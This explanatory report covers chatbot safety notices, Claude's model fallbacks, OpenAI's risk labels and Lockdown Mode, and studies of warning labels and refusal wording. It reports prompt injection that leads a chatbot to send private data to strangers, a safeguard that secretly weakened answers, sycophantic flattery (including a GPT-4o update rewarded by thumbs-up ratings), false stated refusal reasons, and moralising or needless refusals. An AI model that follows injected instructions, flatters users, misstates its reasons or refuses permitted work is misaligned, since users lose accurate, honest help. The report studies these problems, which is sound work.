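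When a safeguard flags a message, Claude switches to a less capable model by default. Users can turn off this setting, which is called "Switch models when a message is flagged". Claude then pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or send it unchanged to the less capable model. The automatic switch is more convenient for most people, but the pause is better for someone who is comparing models or would rather have no answer than a weaker one.

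The topic determines whether the chat falls back to another model, and which one. The table combines the rules for Fable with those in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which is also undated.

| Request | On Fable models | On Opus 5.5 | On Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware | May fall back to Opus 4.8 | May fall back to Opus 4.8 | May fall back to Opus 4.8 |
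| Biology that could help or harm, such as some virology | May fall back to Opus 5 | May fall back to Opus 5 | No fallback, older safeguards apply |
| A narrow set of tasks in building frontier models | May fall back to Opus 5 | May fall back to Opus 5 | No such safeguard |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Claude blocks the attempts in the last row without offering another model. Anthropic classes them as distillation, which means using one model's output to train another. An ordinary question such as "Why did you do that?" doesn't count. On the other topics, the fallback model has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

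Users can report a mistake through "Send feedback", and Anthropic says these reports help it narrow the safeguards. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for programmes that give verified users fewer restrictions in cybersecurity or the life sciences. Anthropic charges customers who pay by use for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those stopped by the biology safeguard. It says that charging for these requests disrupts coordinated attacks, and that it does so in the categories with the fewest false alarms. A biologist may still have to pay for a harmless question to Fable that the safeguard blocks by mistake.

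Anthropic promises that "all fallbacks are transparent," and this seems to be true of its own apps. But many people use Claude through apps that other companies have built on the API. In those apps, a blocked request falls back only if the developer has set this up, and the developer decides what the user sees.

Such an app can easily hide a switch by accident. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a launch-day guide for developers, explains that the API usually marks the point where one model takes over from another. But there is no mark when an answer arrives in pieces and the safeguard acts before the first piece. Later answers in the same conversation can also come directly from the fallback model without a mark. The record of each answer always names the model that wrote it, but the developer has to check the record and display the name.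 Otherwise, users aren't told about the switch, even though Anthropic disclosed it to the developer.

The guide also lists the reasons the API could give for a block at launch, namely cybersecurity, biology and extracting the model's reasoning. Building frontier models isn't on the list because Fable 5 didn't block such requests then. Even a developer who checked every record, as the guide recommends, would have found no sign of a fallback.

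### OpenAI's notices about additional checks

Claude's notice appears after a safeguard has made its decision. OpenAI also has a notice that appears while the system is still deciding. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests in ChatGPT*, an undated OpenAI help page, explains that ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API run extra automated checks on some requests about cybersecurity or biology. The answer then takes longer than usual, and the user doesn't have to do anything. If the system judges that it can answer safely, the response continues. Otherwise, the product may withhold it.

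OpenAI states on its help page that seeing the notice "does not by itself mean" that the company has found a violation of its rules. Suppose a nurse asks about the symptoms of a nerve agent and sees that ChatGPT is running an additional check. She might think that OpenAI suspects her of wrongdoing, but the notice only shows that her question belongs to a group that gets a closer look, and she may have a full answer a few seconds later. Many users will probably never open the help page, so the statement would be more useful in the notice.

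If ChatGPT withholds an answer, OpenAI recommends that users check their request against its rules and, if it is allowed, ask a narrower question with a defensive or preventive purpose. It warns that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed. Users can report a single mistake with the thumbs-down button, where there is one. If ChatGPT keeps blocking harmless requests, they can send OpenAI's support team the exact message they received, the model, the time and a short description of the task. That is a lot of work for someone who wanted a quick answer, so the number of reports is probably a poor measure of the number of mistakes.

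Neither company's help page promises to fully explain why a particular request set off a check. The reasons that chatbots do give may also be inaccurate.

### Labels on risky features

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (13 February 2026) announced a warning that doesn't depend on what the user asks. An "Elevated Risk" label, with an exclamation mark inside a shield, now marks certain features in ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's Atlas browser. The usual risk is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the chatbot in a web page or a file. A chatbot that reads the instructions may follow them and, for example, send the user's private data to a stranger.

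A programmer sees the label when she opens the setting that gives Codex internet access. An explanation next to it describes what will change, what could go wrong and when access is appropriate. She can then decide whether to grant access before any harm is possible, which a notice during a chat wouldn't let her do. But the label stays the same whether Codex is reading a trusted manual or a page full of hidden instructions, so it can't help her notice an attack.

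Besides informing users, the label shifts some of the responsibility to them. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, an undated help page, OpenAI offers these features outside its standard warranties, and users should turn them on only if they understand and accept the risk. OpenAI may remove the label once it considers the risk reasonably small, so a feature without a label is one that OpenAI considers safe enough for general use, though it may still carry some risk.

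People who don't want to take these risks can turn on Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced for organisations in February 2026 and began offering to personal accounts in June. It turns off features that an attacker could use to get data out of a chat. For instance, ChatGPT can then read only stored copies of web pages, and can't carry out long research tasks or act on websites for the user. The web version shows the words "LOCKDOWN MODE" in the message box, which the user can click to turn the mode off for that chat.

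Lockdown Mode blocks live browsing on a cooking site just as it does on a criminal's site because, unlike the other safeguards, it doesn't try to judge what is dangerous. This makes it inconvenient but predictable, and a user who turned it on herself won't be puzzled when a feature is missing.

The name may suggest more protection than the mode gives, though. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, also undated, explains that hidden instructions can still reach ChatGPT through an uploaded file and make its answer wrong. The mode makes it harder, but not impossible, for data to leave the chat, and it doesn't affect Codex's internet access. The label in the text box therefore doesn't mean that the answers are more reliable. Finding out whether people act on warnings and labels like these takes experiments.

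### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know by the start of the interaction that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. It doesn't require a chatbot to disclose that a safeguard has switched models or weakened an answer.

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs. If a reasonable person could mistake such a chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is an AI. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours during long chats that they aren't talking to a human and should take a break. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service.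 This referral is the closest either law comes to requiring a safety notice, but it doesn't tell the user which model is answering.

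## Do warnings and safety labels change what people do?

Chatbots can carry three kinds of label. A general warning, such as the line "AI can make mistakes" under many chat windows, means that any answer might be wrong. A specific warning, such as "This chatbot tends to agree with you", describes a known fault. A certificate means that somebody has examined the system and found it safe or reliable. Warnings are supposed to make people more careful, while certificates are supposed to make them more willing to use systems that are safe or reliable. Researchers have tested all three kinds, but they have mostly measured what people think of a system or intend to do, and much less often what they do.

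### A warning about flattery

Chatbots often flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning protects people from this. The 2,610 participants had all been in a dispute, for example after excluding someone or meddling in someone else's business. Each discussed the dispute with a version of GPT-4o over eight messages. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, whatever had happened.

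One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat, which stayed there throughout:

- a basic label, "This chatbot is AI, not human"
- a flattery warning, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the flattery warning plus a sentence about the harm this does to relationships and well-being.

To measure the chatbot's influence, the researchers asked participants after the chat to rate from 1 to 7 whether they had been in the right. Participants also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. If a warning works, people should be less sure that they were right and more willing to repair the relationship.

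The table shows the effect of each label in standard deviations, compared with no label. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Label | Trust in the chatbot's morals | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic label | no significant change | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Flattery warning | −0.18 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
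| Flattery warning plus harms | −0.16 | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Both flattery warnings lowered trust slightly. An effect size of 0.18 means that a randomly chosen person who saw no label would trust the chatbot more than a randomly chosen person who saw the warning about 55% of the time. People who saw a flattery warning also found the chatbot less objective and said they were less likely to use it again. But they felt just as understood and cared for, and neither measure of influence changed significantly.

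The basic label had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. Participants probably already knew they were talking to an AI, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of laws such as California's, which are meant for users who might mistake a chatbot for a person.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI but not how much it influences them. Even setting aside very small effects, the evidence that warnings don't change the AI's influence is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

 

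Before the study, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. They would count a result as evidence of no meaningful benefit only if its confidence interval excluded a benefit that large. Of the four results on influence for the two flattery warnings, only the stronger warning's effect on willingness to repair meets this standard. The confidence intervals for the other three include benefits as large as 0.17 to 0.20 standard deviations.

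The contrast between trust and influence may also be partly due to statistical thresholds. The flattery warning lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11, which was barely significant (p = .049), and belief in being right by nearly as much, 0.08, which was not significant. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that either warning has a large effect on influence.

Everyone in the experiment talked to a flattering chatbot, so the results can't show how much of the flattery's influence remained despite the warnings. Earlier experiments that included a chatbot that didn't flatter found that flattery makes people less willing to repair a conflict. Nobody checked whether participants later apologised, so even influence was measured by ratings rather than behaviour.

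A warning could plausibly fail here for two reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, which the warnings didn't change. A woman who skipped her sister's wedding may know that the chatbot would have agreed with anyone and still feel better about what she did. People also tend to think that a bias affects others more than themselves, so they may believe the warning but not apply it to their own chat.

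### Lessons about health risks

A longer message can lower trust much more than the usual one-line disclaimer. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared that disclaimer with a series of cards about the risks of asking chatbots about health. Each card named a risk, explained it briefly and gave an example of a bad answer. In one example, a user mentions planning a family with a partner, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband.

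The cards came in four versions. They covered either general risks of language models or risks specific to health, with or without further cards on how language models work and why this causes problems. Participants had to rate the importance of each card and write a short comment after each set. All 500 participants, including those who saw only the disclaimer, then looked at the same five prepared chats on topics such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness.

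| Rating from 1 to 5 | Disclaimer only | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use it | 3.97 | 3.85 |

Trust fell by 0.45 standard deviations. It fell on all four subscales, which covered beliefs about the AI's qualities and people's willingness to depend on it, share information with it and follow its advice. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. The explanations of how language models work had no clear additional effect.

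This effect is larger than that of the flattery banners, but the cards were more like a short lesson than a label. People rated their trust right after studying a series of bad answers, and nobody measured whether the effect lasted. Every participant got some kind of warning, so the experiment also can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect by itself.

The difference in confidence was not significant. Zhou and colleagues had hoped that the cards would raise confidence, but more confidence isn't always better. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about language models were the most confident about when to use them, so some loss of confidence may be an improvement for them. In an exploratory analysis, the cards raised confidence only among people who had done well on a two-question test of AI knowledge. The study didn't give participants decisions to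 make, so it can't show whether the cards improved anyone's decisions.

The cards did make chatbots less attractive relative to ordinary web search for medical questions and for advice on living with a condition, but not for emotional companionship. Many participants commented that people should verify important information, but they rarely mentioned what they would verify or how. Some worried about other users but not about themselves, which fits the explanation that people don't apply general warnings to their own case.

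### A bundle of cues for older adults

A warning can also include advice on what to do. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of two chatbot answers, one about a service or travel decision and one about poor sleep. Half of them saw only the answers. The other half also saw a bundle of two cues under each answer:

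- labels such as "authoritative source A", which didn't refer to real sources
- a short panel stating that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for the reader, and recommending authoritative sources and, where appropriate, professionals.

People who saw the bundle reported a stronger intention to check the answer (4.72 versus 4.41 on a 7-point scale). They found the chatbot slightly less trustworthy, but their intention to rely on it didn't change significantly. They had just read the panel's advice to check, so some may simply have repeated it when the researchers asked about their intentions.

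The trial also included a small test of behaviour. After the questions, participants in both groups could open a panel with information about sources. In the group with the bundle, 42% did so, compared with 27% in the other group. But the group with the bundle also had about twice as many people with a college education, and after adjustment for this and other differences, the result was no longer significant (p = .07). Opening a panel is also much easier than consulting a doctor or comparing websites.

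The researchers always showed the source labels and the panel together, so it is unclear which one worked. The labels may have made the answers look more reliable while the panel made people doubt them, since links raised trust in the experiment by Ding and colleagues even when they were random. Separating the effects would take two more groups, one shown only the labels and one shown only the panel. The answers also contained no errors, so the trial can't show whether the labels and panel together help people reject wrong answers.

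### A disclaimer inside the conversation

*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested a warning with students whose work counted towards a grade. In a Canadian university course on databases, 199 students answered a difficult question alone and could then revise their answer with help from a tutor based on GPT-4. For about half the students, each of the tutor's replies ended with a disclaimer, such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

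The tutor did badly on this question. Students' marks fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1 when they revised their answers, while their confidence in those answers rose by almost a point on a 7-point scale. Marks fell by 0.05 for students who saw the disclaimer and by 0.14 for the others.

The disclaimer may have made students less likely to follow bad advice, but the evidence is weak. The difference in marks narrowly missed significance (p = .06). Students who saw the disclaimer changed fewer answers (1.04 compared with 1.26), but that difference wasn't significant either. Both groups trusted the tutor about equally. Students who saw the disclaimer wrote longer messages to the tutor (26 words on average compared with 22), perhaps because they explained their problem more carefully.

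A disclaimer on every reply, like a hedge on every answer, is likely to help only if the chatbot is wrong often enough, as this tutor was.

### Do place and timing explain the difference?

The classroom disclaimer seems to have worked better than the flattery banners, but there may be no real difference between them. The gap in lost marks in the classroom study is about 0.27 standard deviations, with a rough 95% confidence interval from zero to 0.55. The flattery warnings' estimated effects on belief in being right, 0.08 and 0.09, fall within that range. If the disclaimer did work better, an obvious explanation is that it appeared inside each reply, just when the student had to decide what to do with the advice.

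If there is a real difference, it can't be due only to how long the warning was visible, since the flattery banners stayed on the screen throughout the chat. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also found that a persistent disclaimer improved people's reliance on a language model without making them spend significantly longer on the advice. The questions came from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Highlighting uncertain words and removing direct answers reduced overreliance too, but took more time and did not produce the same overall improvement.

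The task may matter more than the position of the warning. A student who doubts an answer about databases can work through the question again, as the disclaimer prompts her to. Someone who doubts a chatbot's verdict on a quarrel has to judge her own behaviour, and the flattery warnings included no advice on how to do that. To test whether position matters, researchers would have to give everyone the same task and the same warning, placed above the chat for some people and at the end of each reply for others.

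### Certificates and trust labels

Some of the students wanted someone else to take responsibility for the tutor's accuracy. One asked for a guarantee that "any mistakes are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me". A certificate partly meets this demand, but the evidence is mixed on whether it raises trust.

| Study | What people saw | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wischnewski and colleagues | Seals on AI systems | None in general, but higher among people who trusted the issuer |
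| Pfeuffer | Traffic-light labels on invented smart fridges and voice assistants | Higher with a better rating |
| Almeida and colleagues | Certification labels | Higher, which increased adoption |
| Tausch and colleagues | A certificate or a mathematical proof for an automated financial adviser | None |

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a seal is worth about as much as its issuer's reputation. The practitioners interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) also considered the issuer's credibility important, but they disagreed about whether companies should be allowed to certify themselves. There were only 16 of them, and most had technical experience with AI.

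The form of the label may explain some of the disagreement. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, used labels with several levels, so her 100 participants could compare good ratings with bad ones. They rated unlabelled products about the same as products with a middling label. A seal that is either present or absent doesn't allow this comparison, because a product without one may be bad or just untested. Almeida, Glaum and Scott (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, nevertheless found that certification labels increase adoption by increasing trust.

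More trust is only an improvement if the system deserves it. Pfeuffer's products didn't exist, so her participants' trust in them couldn't be right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by Wischnewski, Scharmann and colleagues (2026) in which certificates raised people's trust before they used a system but made them less vigilant.

### Can behaviour change when trust doesn't?

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested whether certificates affect behaviour as well as trust. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser at an online bank should invest. Some had a human adviser. The others had an automated adviser with no quality assurance, with a certificate from the testing organisation TÜV, or with a formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a program always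 has a certain property, such as never recommending risky investments to a cautious client.

| | No assurance | Certified | Formally verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 |
| Invested nothing | 5.4% | 6.2% | 7.5% |

Trust hardly differed, but the median investment was €15,000 higher with the verified adviser than with either of the others. The data don't support Tausch and colleagues' suggestion that seals may affect behaviour without people noticing, though this is possible. If the labels had no effect, differences in average investment at least as large as those observed would appear more than half the time (p = .538). The median is a poor guide because many people chose round numbers such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few different choices could change it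 a lot. Participants also had nothing to lose, because the money was imaginary.

The verification made people feel they understood the adviser better (3.30 on a 5-point scale, compared with 2.95 without assurance), although the study material didn't explain the proof in detail. This could be a problem, since Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that a false sense of understanding makes people rely on AI more.

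The adviser's results affected trust far more than certificates did. At the end, half the participants learned that their adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half learned that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, even though the researchers had named market developments as one reason for the result.

### Notices that a safeguard has acted

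None of these experiments tested a notice that a safeguard has acted or that a product has switched models, so they are only indirect evidence about the notices Claude and ChatGPT display. People may take such a notice more seriously than a permanent banner because it concerns a particular answer. They may also take it as an accusation, or assume that the new answer is completely safe and check it less.

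An experiment could test this with questions whose answers the researchers know. A weaker model would write some of the answers, and only half the participants would see a notice with those answers. The researchers could then compare how often the two groups checked those answers, how many errors they accepted and how many correct answers they rejected.

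## What reasons do chatbots give for declining, and are they the real ones?

A chatbot may write "I can't help with that" for very different reasons, and the user has only the model's text to go by. A product notice that a safeguard has acted can instead be based on a record of what happened.

| Cause | What happens | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgement | Training has made the model likely to decline requests of this kind | "I won't help you read your partner's messages in secret." |
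| A separate filter | Other software stops the request or the answer | "A safety check stopped this response." |
| An instruction from the business | The company that runs the chatbot has told the model to avoid the topic | "In this chat I can only help with orders and returns." |
| Lack of knowledge or ability | The model doesn't have the fact, the tool or the file | "I can't open that link, so I don't know what the contract says." |

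A user needs to know why a chatbot declined because the reason determines what she should do next. If the model can't open a link to a contract, she can paste in the text. If a shop has limited its chatbot to orders and returns, rewording the question won't help, but another chatbot may answer it. If the model has misjudged what she wants, she can explain. If a file she uploaded triggered a filter, explaining may not help while the file is still in the conversation.

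Users find it especially hard to tell when a chatbot is declining because of a business's instructions. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that users may not know about these instructions, and that a business and its users may want different things. If a bank has told its chatbot not to discuss rivals' mortgages, someone who asks about one sees the reply but not the instruction.

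### The reasons that models write

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how models word their refusals. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 12 models, and tested four of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gave them 3,200 results. They took 132 requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse, and 68 from a collection of real chats. The requests covered 14 types of harm, from violent crime to defamation.

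GPT-5.5 then classified the answers according to written rules. To check it, two of the researchers independently classified 100 answers. They agreed with each other on the reason for every refusal, and GPT-5.5 matched their final verdict in 72 of 77.

The classification was based on what each answer did, since models sometimes announce a refusal and then help anyway, or agree to help and then don't. The models declined 77% of the requests, complied fully with 17% and partly with 4%. In most of the remaining cases, a filter blocked the request and no answer came back.

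Each refusal by a model got one of four labels:

| Stated reason | What counts | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The request is harmful, illegal or improper | 70% |
| None | "I can't help with that." | 23% |
| Policy | The model's guidelines or programming forbid it | 6% |
| Inability | The model lacks the knowledge, access or capacity | 1% |

If an answer gave several reasons, only the one closest to the words of refusal counted. The phrase "As an AI" didn't count as a reason.

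Three older models, GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, account for most of the 23% of refusals that gave no reason (390 of 567). GPT-4o usually wrote the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Without these three models, about 84% of refusals gave an ethical reason and 9% gave none, so the overall figures understate how often newer models mention ethics.

| Model | Ethics | None | Policy | Inability |
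|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18% | 68% | 12% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3 | 87% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 77% | 10% | 13% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 5% | 21% | 0% |

The 1% figure for inability is weak evidence about everyday use, because every request in the study was meant to be harmful and the models rarely had reason to say they didn't know the answer. The researchers also queried the models through a developer service, not through a shop's or a bank's chatbot, so the sample probably contains no refusals that a business had ordered. A study of ordinary chats could find quite different shares for each reason.

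How often models declined depended heavily on the type of harm. They declined about 95% of requests about violent crimes, 92% about sex-related crimes and 91% about suicide and self-harm, but only 47% of requests for specialised advice. Li and colleagues also compared the tone of refusals across types of harm, but not the reasons given. Refusals about suicide and self-harm contained the most sympathy and apologies, but about 40% of them still described the request or the intention behind it as wrong.

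### When a reason puts the user in the wrong

Li and colleagues worry about that 40% because of "face", a term from sociology and linguistics for the image of themselves that people want others to accept. Any refusal threatens the user's face a little, and the reason given can make this better or worse because it assigns blame.

Chatbots decline requests by citing inability, policy or ethics. These reasons work in roughly the same way as those a colleague might give a man who asks for a lift home. "My car is full" puts the obstacle on the colleague's side, "The company doesn't allow passengers" blames a third party, and "You shouldn't ask people for favours like that" blames the man who asked. Ethical reasons are the most common kind chatbots give, and also the most likely to make the user feel judged.

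But a chatbot can give an ethical reason without condemning the user, so the 70% is not the share of refusals that do so. The man who wanted to quiet his neighbour's dog with sleeping pills could read "That could kill the dog" or "Drugging an animal is cruel, and I won't be part of it". This study counts both as ethical reasons, but the first is a fact he may not have known, while the second is a judgement of his character.

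The study separately counted refusals that explicitly described the request or its purpose as wrong. These made up 4% of refusals for GPT-4o, 61% for GPT-5.3, 82% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. Newer models tend to be more useful when they decline. Across all the models, 55% of refusals offered some other help and 39% provided it.

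Expressions of concern can also be insulting. When asked for instructions on paralysing someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and recommended that anyone having thoughts of harming others see a mental health professional. That may be good advice for someone who intends harm, but a crime writer would learn from it that the chatbot had taken her for a possible attacker.

How much moral judgement in a refusal matters depends on the request. Few people will object if a chatbot is blunt with somebody looking for images of child abuse. The case against judgement is strongest for suicide and self-harm, where many people already feel ashamed and where, as Li and colleagues point out, clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. However, they studied only the wording of refusals and didn't ask users how the refusals made them feel.

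### Why a stated reason can be wrong

A model writes its reason for declining in the same way as everything else, including the figures it gives for its confidence in its answers. It produces a plausible continuation of the text. The stated reason may match what made the model decline, but nothing in the process guarantees that.

Some stated reasons are plainly false. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a set of examples to learn from. In one, Zephyr, a small and now old model, was asked for code for a malicious program disguised as an ordinary app. It replied that it was "not capable of writing code", which is untrue, and then outlined how a criminal would go about it. In another, Claude 3 Sonnet, also an old model, was asked how to get onto dating apps for casual sex. It answered that its design ruled out explicit sexual content, but the request wasn't for such content.

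Two examples can't show how common this is, but the study's totals suggest that whether a model declines and whether it explains why are partly separate. GPT-4o declined 157 of the 200 requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined 159, but GPT-4o gave a reason 12 times and Sonnet 4.6 gave one 147 times. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, cut the share of refusals without a reason from 18% to 9%, although the number of refusals hardly changed (126 before, 123 after). In GPT-5.3, it raised that share from 9% to 15%. These figures don't prove that the reasons are false, but they do mean that a reason may reflect a model's style as much as its grounds for declining.

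When a filter blocks a request, the model may not receive the filter's decision. Filters blocked 9.5% of the requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro and to Grok 4.20, and 3% of those to Claude Opus 4.6. If a user then asks "Why did you refuse?", the model can answer accurately only if the product has passed that decision on to it. Otherwise it has to guess from the conversation, and the guess will probably sound as confident as any other answer.

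Users may also misread what triggered a refusal, since one of Claude's filters can react to an uploaded file rather than the user's message. If the student with the virology paper asks what was wrong with her question, the model may make up a fault in a harmless request.

A chatbot can give a wrong reason for declining when it has lost access to part of the conversation. In very long chats, ChatGPT may drop the oldest messages, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know which parts the model can still access. If a man asks about a lease he pasted in three hours ago, ChatGPT could say it can't help because he never provided one, when the lease was among the dropped messages.

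Users can't easily check whether a chatbot's stated reason for declining is the real one. Some of OpenAI's models reason in text before they answer, but the company shows users at most a summary of that text. It cites competition and says the text may contain material that breaks the company's rules. Claude's filters block attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

Li and colleagues found that 70% of refusals mentioned ethics, but they did not check whether ethics caused those refusals. The simplest way to check a stated reason is to create the cause of the refusal. Researchers could secretly instruct a model to decline questions about a rival's products, ask it such questions, and count how often it mentions an instruction, invents a moral objection or claims not to know. For refusals that come from the model's own training, they could remove the supposed cause. If a model declines to discuss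 a drug "because you may be under 18", it should stop declining when the user is clearly 50. If it still declines but gives another reason, the first one probably wasn't decisive.

### What the companies' own rules require

A company can require its model to say that it is declining, to say why, or both. OpenAI's Model Spec has been clearer about requiring the model to say that it is declining. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI told the model to "be explicit" when it couldn't carry out an instruction, and then to do the rest of the task. The rule had a caveat for privileged information, which presumably covers a business's confidential instructions. A bank's chatbot could then keep the bank's instructions private while telling a customer that it can't discuss other lenders.

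In the same edition, OpenAI promised ChatGPT's users transparency about "the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior". It planned to provide this mainly by publishing the Model Spec, so a user whose request ChatGPT declines can look up the general rules but may not learn which of them applied to her. OpenAI encouraged businesses that build on its models to follow the same principle but didn't require them to.

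OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, in August 2026 and on 29 October 2026. The latest edition is based on five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that is truthful about what it does can't hold back part of an answer and present the rest as complete. Being truthful about reasons requires less, because a model can do so by giving none.

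Much of the Model Spec's older text seems to have survived. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the latest edition with an earlier one and found the order of authority between OpenAI, businesses and users essentially unchanged. The principles that contain the promise of transparency are also the same. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which is relevant to refusals when a model lacks the knowledge or tools to help. The October edition dropped most of the detailed guidance on style, so earlier instructions about the tone of a refusal may no longer apply.

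Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz says it emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI relies on rules of action. He thinks the October revision has widened this difference.

Such documents also don't reliably predict what users will see. OpenAI stated in the 2025 edition of its Model Spec that its released models didn't yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, although the Model Spec discouraged flattery. OpenAI attributed this partly to training that rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings.

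Both documents are addressed to models, but a filter is a separate program, so what the user learns when it acts depends on how the company designs the product. Claude Fable 5 originally had a safeguard that secretly weakened some answers. No rule about how a model should word its refusals would have exposed this safeguard, because there was no refusal.

### How much should a refusal explain?

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) make the strongest demand, arguing in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that there is no point in building machines that can refuse unless they can also give considered reasons. Their examples are mostly robots, such as a taxi that won't make an illegal U-turn for a passenger hurrying to hospital. The passenger needs the reason to judge whether the taxi is right, whether she can overrule it, and what she would be liable for if she did.

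One proposal is to require a different kind of reason for each kind of refusal. If a task is impossible, the machine should report what it tried and what happened. If the task is dangerous, the machine should support this with a safety analysis. If the task breaks a rule, the machine should name the rule and explain why it exists. "It's against my guidelines" would not be enough, because it doesn't identify the rule or its purpose.

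Slavkovik and colleagues would also let people overrule some refusals. A person could accept a danger to herself, or insist on something illegal or unethical if she took responsibility for it. She couldn't overrule a refusal if the machine was unable to do the task or if doing it would endanger others.

This is hard to apply to chatbots. One of their examples is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords. They treat the refusal as a moral objection, which the user could overrule. Yet the emails would harm strangers who never agreed to the risk, which is their reason for not letting users overrule refusals that protect others. An anonymous chatbot user can also promise to take responsibility and then disappear.

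Their basic point holds even when the user can't overrule the refusal. The person who asked about dating apps could see from Claude's reason that Claude had misread the request, and could correct the misreading. With only "I can't assist with that request", they would not have known what to correct. A specific reason also makes it easier to report a mistake to the company, or to see that another source would be better.

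One argument for keeping refusals brief is that a detailed reason can help people misuse the chatbot. If it explains that it won't improve a program because the program hides from antivirus software, a criminal knows which part to leave out of the next request. A detailed reason can also be a false accusation, because it often rests on a guess about what the user intends. It also gives the model room to preach. GPT-5.3 recommended an alternative as morally better in half of its refusals, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 29%. Qwen3-32B (with reasoning) added a general principle, such as "everyone deserves respect", to a quarter of its refusals, which GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.6 rarely did.

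If the reasons chatbots state are often inaccurate, that is another argument for brief refusals. A user given a false reason may spend an hour fixing the wrong thing, which she is less likely to do if she knows she hasn't been told why the chatbot declined.

Most of these objections are to explaining exactly what triggered the refusal or guessing at the user's motives. They apply much less to plainly saying what kind of obstacle it was, what the answer leaves out and where else the user might go. "I've left out the dose because it could kill the dog. A vet can suggest safe ways to calm him" is specific without accusing the man of anything or helping him do harm.

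When a filter blocks a request, the product is better placed than the model to give the reason. The filtering software can record which check blocked the request, and a notice can take the category from that record. Naming the category gives an attacker some information, but far less than naming the exact words would. For the model to answer questions about the block afterwards, the product has to give it the same record.

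## Does explaining a refusal make it more acceptable?

People prefer a refusal with a reason to a bare "I can't help with that", but usually only slightly. Giving them part of what they asked for makes a much bigger difference.

In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one on refusals due to the model's technical limits and one on refusals due to its rules. People found brief refusals without a reason more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally liked the "diverting" style, which steers the user towards something else.

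### One request, five replies

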